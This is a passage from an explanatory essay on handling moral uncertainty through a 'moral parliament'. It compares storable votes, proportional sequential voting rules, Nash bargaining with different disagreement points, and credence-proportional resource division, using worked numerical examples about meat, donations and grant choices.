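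But the theorem covers less than the contributor suggests. It applies only to choices among three or more options, and majority voting between two options meets both conditions. It also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so it doesn't cover range voting on a common scale, which meets both conditions but requires the intertheoretic comparisons that the parliament avoids. Nor does it apply to a real lottery, which isn't deterministic, although Ecoffet and Lehman warn that random rules have serious problems. The theorem also doesn't address how much influence a theory with 10% credence should have.

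### Storing votes for later decisions

The pretended lottery gives a minority something to trade by making every vote seem valuable. Other rules let a minority save voting power for later decisions. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed one such rule, storable votes, for committees that meet periodically to make yes-or-no decisions. Each member has a fixed stock of votes and can cast several on one decision. According to *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, members do best to cast more votes the more they care about a decision, though the exact strategy is difficult to calculate. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) treats storable votes as a way for voters to trade votes with themselves.

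Suppose every delegate in the ten-decision example has ten votes. The strict delegates put all 100 of theirs on meat. If the permissive delegates spread their 900 votes evenly, they have 90 on each decision and lose on meat. But if they expect this, they can put 101 votes on meat and still have 799 for the other nine decisions, where the strict side has none left. They can therefore block the strict view without losing any other decision. With vote trading, the permissive delegates would at least have received something for giving way.

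*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman 2005) similarly concludes that a minority wins only when its preference is strong and the majority's is weak, because the majority can typically outvote it. The majority's main difficulty is not knowing where the minority will concentrate its votes. The permissive side has only 900 votes and would need 1,010 to put 101 on each of ten decisions, so it can't defend them all. But it doesn't need to if everyone can see which decision the strict view cares about most.

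Evidence from human voters also suggests that minorities win only occasionally. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey responses to simulate elections in which each voter had one bonus vote. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85–95% chance that total welfare rose.

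*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez 2019) compared storable votes with quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes on an issue rises with the square of their number. In 10,000 simulated sets of elections on four California propositions, quadratic voting produced more minority victories and higher average welfare, but also more victories that lowered total welfare. These welfare figures depend on comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, and the moral parliament avoids the equivalent comparison between theories.

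Ecoffet and Lehman designed a version for moral theories called Nash voting. Each theory spends an equal budget on votes for or against actions as decisions arise, and its votes are scaled by its credence. They found that raising the stakes for one theory doesn't always raise its influence, because a theory with little at stake has no reason to spend less. An option that no theory ranks first can't win, even if it is the obvious compromise.

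### Proportional rules for a series of decisions

Storable votes help a minority on the decisions it values most but do not guarantee it any influence. A newer family of rules guarantees some influence by requiring proportionality across the whole series of decisions. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) explains that requiring proportionality within each decision separately does not guarantee any influence to a group with less than half the votes, even if its members agree about everything.

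In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) name the moral parliament as a possible application of proportional voting rules, which could simulate bargaining that is otherwise hard to make precise. Voters approve one or more options in each round. The paper examines three rules which guarantee that if 10% of the voters agree in every round, at least 10% of the decisions, rounded down to a whole number, each have the approval of at least one member of that group. Each rule can be applied to the ten-decision example, with delegates approving only their own side's option.

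The first, Sequential Phragmén, takes its name from a method proposed for Swedish elections in the 1890s. Each decision creates one unit of "load" for its supporters to share, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest load on any supporter as low as possible. Each permissive victory adds 1/90 to the load of each permissive delegate. A ninth victory would bring that load to 1/10, the same load that each of the ten strict delegates would bear for their first victory. The strict view therefore wins either the ninth or the tenth decision. If the meat vote comes first, the strict view loses it, because its delegates cannot use a future turn early. If the meat vote comes last, they can abstain on the ninth decision to save their turn for it.

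Under the Method of Equal Shares, each delegate has a budget of 1 and each decision costs 10, the number of delegates divided by the number of rounds. Supporters of an option split its cost, and the rule picks the option that costs each supporter the least. The permissive delegates pay for the first nine decisions, which uses up their combined budget of 90, and the strict delegates then decide the tenth, whatever its subject.

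Proportional Approval Voting considers all ten decisions together and chooses the outcomes with the highest total score. Each delegate adds 1 point for the first decision that goes their way, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Giving the strict view one decision adds 10 points from its 10 delegates and removes 90 × 1/10 = 9 points from the other 90. Giving it a second would add 5 points and remove 10, so the strict view gets exactly one. The total is the same whichever decision it gets.

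All three rules protect a view's share of the decisions, but they don't ensure that it wins the ones it values most. The one decision the strict view wins is worth 100 to it if it is the meat vote and 1 if it is any other. The average over the ten decisions is 10.9, the same as the strict view's expected total from a lottery with no trading. *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) has voters assign each issue a numerical value. Using these values would let the rule take the importance of meat into account, but it would also give delegates a reason to exaggerate.

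The guarantee can lower the total number of approvals that the chosen options receive, which is the measure used in Teh's *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026). In a moral parliament, dividing this total by the number of delegates gives the number of decisions that the person can expect to be permissible. In the ten-decision example, the majority's options would get 900 approvals, and giving one decision to the strict view lowers the total to 820, so the person can expect 8.2 of her choices to be permissible instead of 9. Teh proves that for guarantees that grow with the size of the group, the worst-case loss can remain large even over many rounds.

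A fair share of influence makes sense for citizens, who have a claim to it. It is less clear why a person should do something she is 90% sure is wrong so that a theory has its share, especially on a question that matters little even according to that theory.

*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) uses rankings instead of approvals. A ranking doesn't show where a voter stops finding options acceptable, so the paper requires the guarantees to hold for every admissible cut-off. No rule can then ensure the strongest standard guarantee, which requires at least one member of every group to be satisfied with the group's full share of decisions.

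This may not matter much to a single moral theory. All its delegates have the same ranking, so a decision that satisfies one of them satisfies them all. A weaker guarantee is enough for a group that agrees in every round. Hazon and colleagues present a rule that provides it, as long as the rule is given the number of rounds and the cut-off in each round is the same for everyone. An alliance is harder to protect. The three theories that reject Kira's pork pie, for example, agree about pork but not about clams. If the cut-off can change from round to round, even a rule that is given every ranking in advance can't always guarantee such a group a single decision.

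These models generally treat decisions as separate, but moral decisions often restrict one another. Someone who promises her savings to a charity may no longer be able to buy a house. In *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024) found that when one decision restricts another, voting rules can always meet the standard proportionality guarantees only for limited classes of agenda, though they can meet them approximately for a broader class.

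None of these rules gives a minority view reliable influence over the issue it cares about most without strong assumptions about what the delegates know, whether they report their values honestly, or when decisions arise. Newberry and Ord expected difficulties of this kind when they compared specifying the parliament to solving the problem of ideal government. They point out that political theory has no accepted solution to borrow, but they consider this a challenge to overcome "and not a knock-out blow".

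## Replacing the vote with a bargaining formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep the parliament's bargaining but replace its vote with a formula from economics. Each moral theory is a single bargainer, weighted according to the person's credence in it, and the formula selects the outcome. The formula also provides a rule for choosing among deals that would benefit both sides, which Newberry and Ord left out.

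### The formula

John Nash published the original version in 1950, for parties who could all gain by cooperating but disagree about how. The Nash bargaining solution is the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if they reach no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version that raises each gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory. With two theories, the score of an option a is

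(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

and each further theory adds another factor. Here u₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of a according to the first theory, d₁ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point according to the same theory, and p₁ is the person's credence in it. The options include lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one act and a 70% chance of another. The model assumes that every theory values a lottery at the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

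Multiplying the gains favours balanced outcomes. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of two equally weighted parties who could gain 4 each or gain 2 and 6. Both options total 8, but the product is 16 for the first and 12 for the second. The exponents give more weight to the more probable theories. Halving the gain of a theory with 90% credence cuts the score by about 46%, while halving the gain of a theory with 10% credence cuts it by about 7%. Dividing the latter theory into two identical versions with 5% each doesn't change the score, because x^0.05 × x^0.05 = x^0.1, so the counting problem with My Favourite Theory doesn't arise.

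The unit in which a theory measures choiceworthiness doesn't affect which option the bargaining formula selects. Suppose a person is evenly divided between two theories and has three options. Option A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B is worth 0.7 on both, and C is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The disagreement point is worth 0 on both. B scores √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7, and an even lottery between A and C scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. If we multiply all the second theory's numbers by 100, B scores √(0.7 × 70) = 7 and the lottery scores √(0.5 × 50) = 5. Every score is ten times larger, so B still wins. Under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, the same change would make C the best option, with an expected score of 50 against 35.35 for B.

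Nash showed that his unweighted formula is the only one that meets four conditions. First, changing the units used to measure a party's utility doesn't change the outcome. Second, no available alternative to the chosen option is better for one party without being worse for another. Third, parties in identical positions do equally well. Fourth, removing an option that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

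Economists dispute the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. One objection is that a party's best possible result may reasonably affect what it settles for, even if that result was never likely. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) notes that criticism of the condition led economists to propose rival formulas, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), Nash's formula tends to respond more strongly to one party's bargaining advantage, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution favours equal shares when each party could, hypothetically, have obtained everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine only Nash's formula, so some of their results might not hold for the rivals.

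### What a minority view gets

If two people fail to agree on the price of a house, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Bargaining between moral theories in one person's head has no comparable default outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore let the theorist choose the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, and they consider three main candidates.

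One possible disagreement point is the worst case, called the anti-utopia point, where each theory gets the lowest value that any available option has for it. The person may have no option that produces this outcome, since the worst option on one theory is often the best on another. A second is the random dictator point, which applies the random dictator lottery to theories instead of delegates. The third is an outside default, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons. The choice matters because a deal must be at least as good for each theory as the disagreement point, and a theory with little to lose from disagreement has a strong bargaining position.

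The simplest case has two options and uses the worst-case disagreement point. Suppose the person in the meat case has nothing else to decide, and let q be the probability that she eats meat. The permissive view's gain is proportional to q and the strict view's gain to 1 − q, so the score is proportional to q^0.9 × (1 − q)^0.1. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the score is 0.9 log q + 0.1 log(1 − q), and its slope is 0.9/q − 0.1/(1 − q). The score is highest where the slope is zero, at q = 0.9, so she holds a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat and a 10% chance of abstaining.

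The strict view gets its 10% share no matter how wrong it considers eating meat, because the seriousness only multiplies the score by a constant. The random dictator point gives the same lottery. As in the trolley case, the two theories have nothing to trade.

A compromise option changes this. If the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under the two theories, and the disagreement point is the worst case, the formula selects the compromise whenever the person's credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness does the same if we read the numbers on a common scale.

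The two methods differ outside that range. At 90% credence in the first theory, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness selects that theory's favourite, while the bargaining formula gives the favourite a two-thirds chance and the compromise a one-third chance. Compared with a lottery at credence odds between the two extremes, the formula leaves the first theory's expected value at 0.9 and raises the second's from 0.1 to about 0.23.

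### How much depends on the disagreement point

The formula can also determine how generous a deal should be in the ten-decision example. Here it treats the ten decisions as a single choice, which affects the answer. When the permissive view values meat at 1, the worst-case and random dictator disagreement points both lead to the full swap, and the person abstains from meat.

When the permissive view values meat at 20, the delegates in the earlier example could agree on anything from 1 to 45 votes, and the number the formula gives depends heavily on the disagreement point. In every row of this table, the permissive view wins the other nine decisions.

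| Disagreement point | Chance that she abstains from meat | Strict view's expected total | Permissive view's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for each view | 55% | 55 | 99 |
| Random dictator | 15% | 15.3 | 106.9 |
| Default of following the permissive view on everything | 0% | 0 | 110 |

Starting from the random dictator point, the permissive view keeps 90% of the benefit of trading, in line with its credence. Starting from the worst case, it gets 90% of the 110 it could have won, or 99. It could expect the same without a deal, so the strict view takes the whole benefit of the trade. If the person's default is to follow the permissive view on everything, any change would make that view worse off, so there is no deal. Her credences are the same in all three rows. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that no way of choosing the disagreement point seems uniquely compelling. This is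 a serious gap, because the choice can move the chance of abstaining from 0% to 55%.

They do give a reason to refine the worst-case point. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
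| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease affecting humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he splits his credence evenly between the two theories. Without the rat research, the worst case is 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second. The gains from eradicating the disease multiply to 5 × 9 = 45, while cash transfers and leaflets each score zero, so he funds the eradication. If someone submits the rat proposal, the first theory's worst case falls to −50. The gains from cash transfers now multiply to 60 × 10 = 600 and those from eradication to 65 × 9 = 585. He therefore switches to cash transfers, even though he would never fund the rat proposal.

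The remedy is to take the worst case only over options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. This excludes the rat research. Versions of Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness that put theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their numbers have the same weakness, and the same remedy works for them.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

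Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test for fanaticism with the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She has read that about 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, 11 or 12 orders of magnitude more than there are humans. Her credence that insects are sentient is tiny but far exceeds 10^−11. She therefore devotes almost all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, even though she is almost sure that doing so is worthless.

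Under the bargaining formula, a larger number of insects doesn't give the insect theory more power, because it only multiplies the values that theory assigns to outcomes. If Heiyau must choose between helping insects and a more conventional project, and the disagreement point is the worst case, the formula has her help insects with a probability equal to her credence that they matter.

Other disagreement points can still let an improbable theory dictate the choice. Call the conventional option a₁, the insect option a₂, the conventional theory's numbers u₁ and the insect theory's numbers u₂. The formula selects a₂ outright if

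p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))].

The first fraction compares what the conventional theory loses by conceding with how much more it would lose without an agreement. The second equals 1 if, according to the insect theory, disagreement is exactly as bad as the conventional option.

Suppose the insect theory has 1% credence, so p₂/p₁ is 1/99, or about 0.0101. The conventional theory assigns 101 to its own project, 100 to the insect project and 0 to the disagreement point. The insect theory assigns 1 to its own project and 0 to the other two. The right side is then 1/100 × 1 = 0.01, which is less than 0.0101, so the insect project is chosen with certainty.

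The conventional theory gives up very little in this example, so the result hardly seems fanatical. Heiyau's other theories regard the insect project as worthless, so if the disagreement point is doing nothing, they gain nothing by agreeing to it and would never fully concede. When the second fraction is 1, a theory with 1% credence can dictate a costly choice only if, on the conventional theory, failing to agree would do more than 99 times as much further damage as the concession. A disagreement point that bad would be strange for a person deliberating alone, though less strange if one bargainer could make threats.

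Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition. They conclude that the formula resists fanaticism better than Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness does, but is not immune to it. They are also unsure whether resisting fanaticism is a virtue. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that any rule that avoids fanaticism must be objectionably timid, because it will refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid an arbitrarily small reduction in its probability.

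### The objection to gambling

A person who follows the formula will sometimes choose between moral theories by lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate why this is odd with the example of James, who has a fixed budget to give away and is unsure whether a poverty programme or an animal welfare programme does more good per pound. Many people in his position want to give something to both. If the value each theory assigns to its preferred programme is proportional to the money spent on it, and the disagreement point is the worst case, the formula supports splitting the budget in proportion to his credence in each theory.

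However, it is equally satisfied if James tosses a weighted coin and gives the whole budget to the winner, because the expected amount for each programme is the same. Most people who want to split their donations would not be as happy with the coin. One defence is that if many donors tossed coins, their combined money would be divided in roughly the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination between donors, when one should first work out what a single donor ought to do.

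Maximising the product is the same as maximising p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂). A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so the formula avoids outcomes that are good on one theory and poor on another. But it averages over factual uncertainty before taking the logarithm, so it doesn't penalise a gamble that is equally risky on every theory.

Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and a fair coin is about to land. Act a is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Act b is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second either way. Act a therefore has an expected value of 1.5 on each theory. With a disagreement point of zero, the formula ranks act a higher, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 is more than 2 × 1 = 2. Yet however the coin lands, each act is worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, so it is hard to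 see what makes act a safer.

The formula also conflicts with the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Suppose a person is evenly divided between two theories. Option A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and option B is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The formula gives both options a score of zero, so it ranks them equally. By Independence, an even lottery between them should be no better than A alone, but it scores 0.5.

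Economists make the same complaint about bargaining between people. When two people want one indivisible item, Nash's formula prescribes a coin toss, even though it would not select either allocation outright. According to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), a rational decision maker would randomise only if she were indifferent between the outcomes, so the Nash solution is not rational. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) draws the same conclusion about the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

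Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the conflict with Independence as an objection in itself, since any method that truly differs from Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness must violate some axiom of expected utility theory. That is fair, but the violation creates a practical problem. Suppose the person tosses the coin and it selects A. She can still choose B, so she faces the same decision as before, and if she applies the formula again she will have to toss again. She needs another reason to stick with the first result.

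In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, citing the way bargaining treats gambles and its dependence on how the person groups her decisions. In the abstract published in 2024, they call the comparison an open question. They say the formula does much of what supporters of the parliament hoped for, but so does a version of Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness that scales theories by the structure of their own numbers.

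### Dividing the resources first

Another group of proposals gives each theory its own resources before the bargaining starts. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) has a morally uncertain person divide her money and time among imaginary sub-agents in proportion to her credence in their theories. The sub-agents then trade with one another or act separately. Lloyd's 2022 working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, models the theories as property owners in a market. Plant and Lloyd later developed a joint version, the Moral Marketplace Theory, with Patrick Kaczmarek. Under all these proposals, the disagreement point for a divisible resource is what happens if each theory's share is spent as that theory recommends.

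Kaczmarek and colleagues start with the example of Jane, who is giving away her fortune. On one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and on the other, she should fund local soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in the first theory, and by each theory's standard, its own cause is five times as good per dollar as the other. If she spends d% on deworming, the expected choiceworthiness on a common scale is 260 + 0.8d, so under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness she gives everything to deworming. In the market, neither theory's representative can offer the other anything worth having, so Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

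Philanthropists already do something similar. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and allocates money to each of several worldviews it finds plausible.

Nash's formula can also produce a 60/40 split, but only under narrower conditions. Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory is risk-averse, so that a share h of the budget has value √h. On this theory, a guaranteed 36% of the budget is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, because √0.36 = 0.6.

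The health theory will therefore accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. With the random dictator disagreement point, the formula gives it only about half the money. With the worst-case point, its share is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less because of its attitude to gambles. If the health theory owns 60% of the budget from the start, it faces no gamble and can spend its share.

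Ownership also explains why James should split his donation instead of tossing a coin. Each theory already has its own money to spend, and neither would gain by trading it for a chance at the whole donation.

The outcome departs from a proportional split when the theories can do better together. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. Acting separately, one representative would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The result is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism. Funding the two opposing programmes equally gives both theories 0, while putting everything into nets gives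 both 3, and the unweighted Nash formula selects the nets.

If Jane instead has 80% credence in total utilitarianism, the disagreement point is worth 6 on that theory and −6 on anti-natalism. By the same formula, she should spend about 56% on fertility and 44% on nets. Anti-natalism has only 20% credence, but 44% of the money moves away from the majority's first choice because the minority's share could otherwise have undone part of the majority's work. Both sides benefit from the deal, but a view gains bargaining power when its preferred spending would counteract what others are doing.

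Dividing resources by credence helps a minority view mainly by guaranteeing it something to spend, even if it makes no trades with other theories. A theory with one-in-a-million credence starts with a millionth of the resources, however high its stakes. Plant thinks that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view on giving, and the rest in common-sense morality, would give away about a tenth of her money or slightly more.

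The method has more trouble with indivisible choices. Plant considers someone choosing between meat and salad who has 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong. A smaller portion of meat would still be seriously wrong on one view, and a lottery would ignore the stakes. He thinks the sub-agents would bargain over time, with one conceding the meal in return for something later. He admits that the stronger sub-agent might overpower the weaker one, in which case the method would behave like My Favourite Theory. But he replies that the weaker one could refuse to cooperate later, when the stronger one needs its resources.

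For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues use their lottery with contracts, which can produce a compromise. For example, a rescuer can block one of two flooding mineshafts to save either the ten giraffes in one or the twenty canaries in the other. If she blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. She is evenly split between Singer's view that the animals count equally and the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to an even lottery between the two, so they agree to block neither.

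Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions of their theory for cases where no contract settles the matter. The person either actually holds the lottery or takes the option most likely to win it. The second version avoids acting at random but has the same weakness as Bostrom's pretended lottery.

Another problem is that a sub-agent may oppose moral inquiry. Plant describes a philanthropist with 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another who suspects that further study would leave her at 50% each. The sub-agent for the 60% theory would oppose the study because it expects to lose ground. The example is slightly flawed, because a consistent person who expected to end up at 50% would already be there.

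Lloyd answers this more neatly: each agent is certain that its own theory is true, so it expects any reliable inquiry to vindicate it. In his example, two agents who expect to compromise on an option worth 900 would each give up as many as 100 units to consult an infallible oracle, because each expects 1,000 after consulting it. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness gives the same figure, but the agents reach it through certainty that must be mistaken in at least one of them.

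Lloyd also addresses theories that don't value a gamble at its average result. Nash's formula can't handle them, so Lloyd replaces it with a rule that uses only rankings. Among the deals that are efficient and acceptable to everyone, this rule selects the one that the least satisfied party ranks highest.

It is less clear whether a proportional split is reasonable. Lloyd notes that investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while otherwise similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds do the reverse. Splitting donations might be the same kind of mistake. He replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection better, and that one of the main justifications for maximising expected value does not apply to moral uncertainty. Someone who bets repeatedly on a die can expect her luck to even out,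 but a false moral theory is false every time she acts on it.

This weakens the case for Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, but it doesn't show that a person should divide her money in proportion to her credence in each theory. If the two theories' numbers are on the same scale, Jane's 60/40 split has an expected choiceworthiness of 308, about 9% less than the 340 from giving everything to deworming.

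Lloyd denies that theories ever share a scale. His best evidence comes from comparing the theory that we should maximise total happiness with the theory that we should maximise average happiness. Suppose a unit of total happiness matters as much on the first theory as a unit of average happiness does on the second. Then raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness makes 12 billion times as much difference on the first theory as on the second, which seems absurd. Any other exchange rate gives absurd results in other cases.

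That is persuasive for theories that measure different things, but less so for two utilitarian theories that differ only over whether animals count. MacAskill and his co-authors offer this pair as an obvious case of a shared scale. Lloyd objects that human welfare may matter less on the theory that includes animals, since it is no longer the only thing that matters. But people who come to believe that pigs count don't usually seem to care less about saving a human life.

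## Deciding issues one at a time or all together

Vote trading and the Nash formula both help a minority view by letting it give way on some issues in return for winning others, so its gains depend on which issues the delegates consider together. Newberry and Ord point out that a person could use the parliament to choose one meal, to settle what she generally eats for dinner, or to make one decision covering every choice she will ever face. Broader decisions leave more room for compromise, but they make it harder to work out what the delegates would agree on.

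### One decision and nothing to trade

In 2014 a contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* described a person with only one decision to make, between A and B. She gives 49% credence to a theory that rates A vastly worse than B, and 51% to a theory that rates A a tiny bit better. The delegates therefore vote 51 to 49 for A, which the contributor thought was a bad outcome. It also seemed wrong to the contributor to exclude such cases, because a person might have an important decision to make on her deathbed, with no later decisions for the delegates to bargain over.

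One reply was that the delegates should bargain before they know which decisions will arise, and agree on what to do in every situation that might come up. Suppose the person in the meat case will face only one decision, and her delegates think it is equally likely to be any of the ten in the earlier example. This divides every expected value in the example by ten, so the same swap still benefits both sides. If the decision turns out to be about meat, she does not eat it.

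However, the result depends on how likely the delegates think each decision is. If they think there is more than about a 71% chance that the decision will be about meat, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, the strict delegates can no longer get a majority, because their votes on the other decisions are too unlikely to matter. It is unclear where imaginary delegates should get these probabilities when the person knows exactly which decision she faces.

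Another contributor worked through a small example of bargaining in advance. A person has two-thirds credence in one theory and one-third in another, and will face either a choice between A and B or one between C and D, with equal probability. The more probable theory favours A and C and gives the first choice twice as much weight as the second. The less probable theory favours B and D and gives the second choice twice as much weight as the first. The unweighted Nash formula, starting from the random dictator point, selects A if the first choice arises and gives D a 75% chance if the second does. If the delegates waited to see which choice had arisen, the more probable theory would win either vote.

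Another proposed fix was to add dummy bills when the parliament has very little to decide. The delegates would believe that these bills were real and trade votes on them, but the person would never carry them out. The contributor who suggested this called it "quite ugly", and it also makes the verdict depend on a made-up issue. Suppose the ten strict delegates can trade their votes on one dummy bill for votes on meat. If the permissive delegates value the bill five times as much as meat, the strict side can get up to 60 votes on meat, and the person may abstain. If they value it three times as much, the strict side can get at most 40, and she eats the meat. In either case, the permissive delegates get nothing real for the votes they give up on meat.

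The person who raised the case preferred a third fix, counting how strongly the delegates feel. This amounts to range voting, which has the same problem here as in the meat vote. Scoring on a common scale brings back fanaticism. If delegates instead give scores from 0 to 1, a vote between only two options is equivalent to counting delegates, so the more probable theory wins.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, draws the same conclusion for any method that doesn't use intertheoretic comparisons. Without them, we can say only that the two theories in such a case disagree and one is slightly more probable. He finds it hard to see how a conscientious person could do anything except follow the more probable one. This argument makes the verdict for A easier to accept in isolation, but it causes problems when a person faces a series of decisions.

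### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much the grouping of decisions matters with the earlier case of the person evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, whom they call Jenny. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to give money. Each cell of the table gives the choiceworthiness of a combination of choices, first according to utilitarianism and then according to common-sense morality.

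| | Kill one person | Let two people die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Donate to local homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the two choices as separate problems, then under the Nash formula with the worst-case disagreement point she should toss a fair coin for each. Each of the four combinations then has a 25% chance, including killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, which is worth −9 on both theories. The expected choiceworthiness is 0 on both.

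If she treats the choices as one problem, the formula selects the combination worth 9 on both theories. The disagreement point is −10 on each theory, so this combination gains 19 on each, and the product of the gains is 361. Each of the two combinations that is best on one theory is worth −10 on the other, so its product is zero, and no lottery has a product above 361. She therefore lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk.

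The parliament has the same problem. Suppose Jenny's credence in utilitarianism is 51%. In separate sessions, the utilitarian delegates win both votes by 51 to 49, so she kills the person, although utilitarianism puts only 1 point on that choice and common-sense morality puts 19. In a joint session, the two sides would make the swap described earlier.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable method should satisfy a condition they call small-world consistency: it should give structurally the same solution across a wide variety of ways of dividing a person's decisions into smaller problems. In principle, the most fundamental model of a decision includes everything the person will ever decide, but this is impractical, and no single way of dividing up a life is the correct one. The Nash approach fails this condition in Jenny's case.

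Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness gives her the same answer whether she decides the two issues separately or together. If the numbers in the table are on a common scale, killing the person has an expected advantage of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 19 = −9, and giving to extinction risk has an expected advantage of 9. She can work out each figure without considering the other choice, provided both theories treat the two issues as separable.

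The parliament can't meet the condition just by using a better voting rule. In a single choice between two options, a method without intertheoretic comparisons can use only the person's credences. If it must also give the same answers when she considers many such choices together, the more probable theory wins all of them. A minority view can win the issue it cares about most only if the results depend on how the issues are grouped.

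### Sequences that are worse on every theory

Separate sessions can also produce cyclic verdicts, in which each option loses to another. Newberry and Ord consider three equally probable theories that rank three options as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is the moral version of Condorcet's paradox in voting theory. Each session has only one issue and two options, so the delegates have nothing to trade.

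Suppose A, B and C are charities, and switching from one to another costs the person £1,000 in fees. On all three theories, the fee is a loss, but a smaller one than the difference between any two charities. She supports A and gets a chance to switch to C, which her parliament approves. She later gets chances to switch to B and then back to A, and it approves those too. She is now supporting A again but has lost £3,000. On every theory, this is worse than keeping A, so the delegates would have unanimously rejected the three switches if they had considered them together.

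Economists call a sequence of trades like this a money pump. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the main rivals of My Favourite Theory either face moral money pumps or need a non-arbitrary way to make intertheoretic comparisons.

A sequence of separate decisions can turn out worse on every theory than another available sequence, even when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose three equally probable theories disagree about three issues. On each issue, a different theory stands alone and values winning at 5, while the other two oppose it and each value winning at 1. In separate sessions, the lone theory always loses by two to one, so each theory wins the two issues it cares less about and gets a total of 2. If the lone theory won every time, each would get 5. Newberry and Ord say that in separate sessions the parliament can't recognise that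 a theory's delegates should concede a minor decision now to win a more important one later, even if all the theories agree that this combination is best.

In Gustafsson's version, a person has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to hear a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She doesn't know which one it will favour. After hearing it, she will choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a bold option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other. If the parliament meets after she hears the argument, the bold option wins by 60 to 40.

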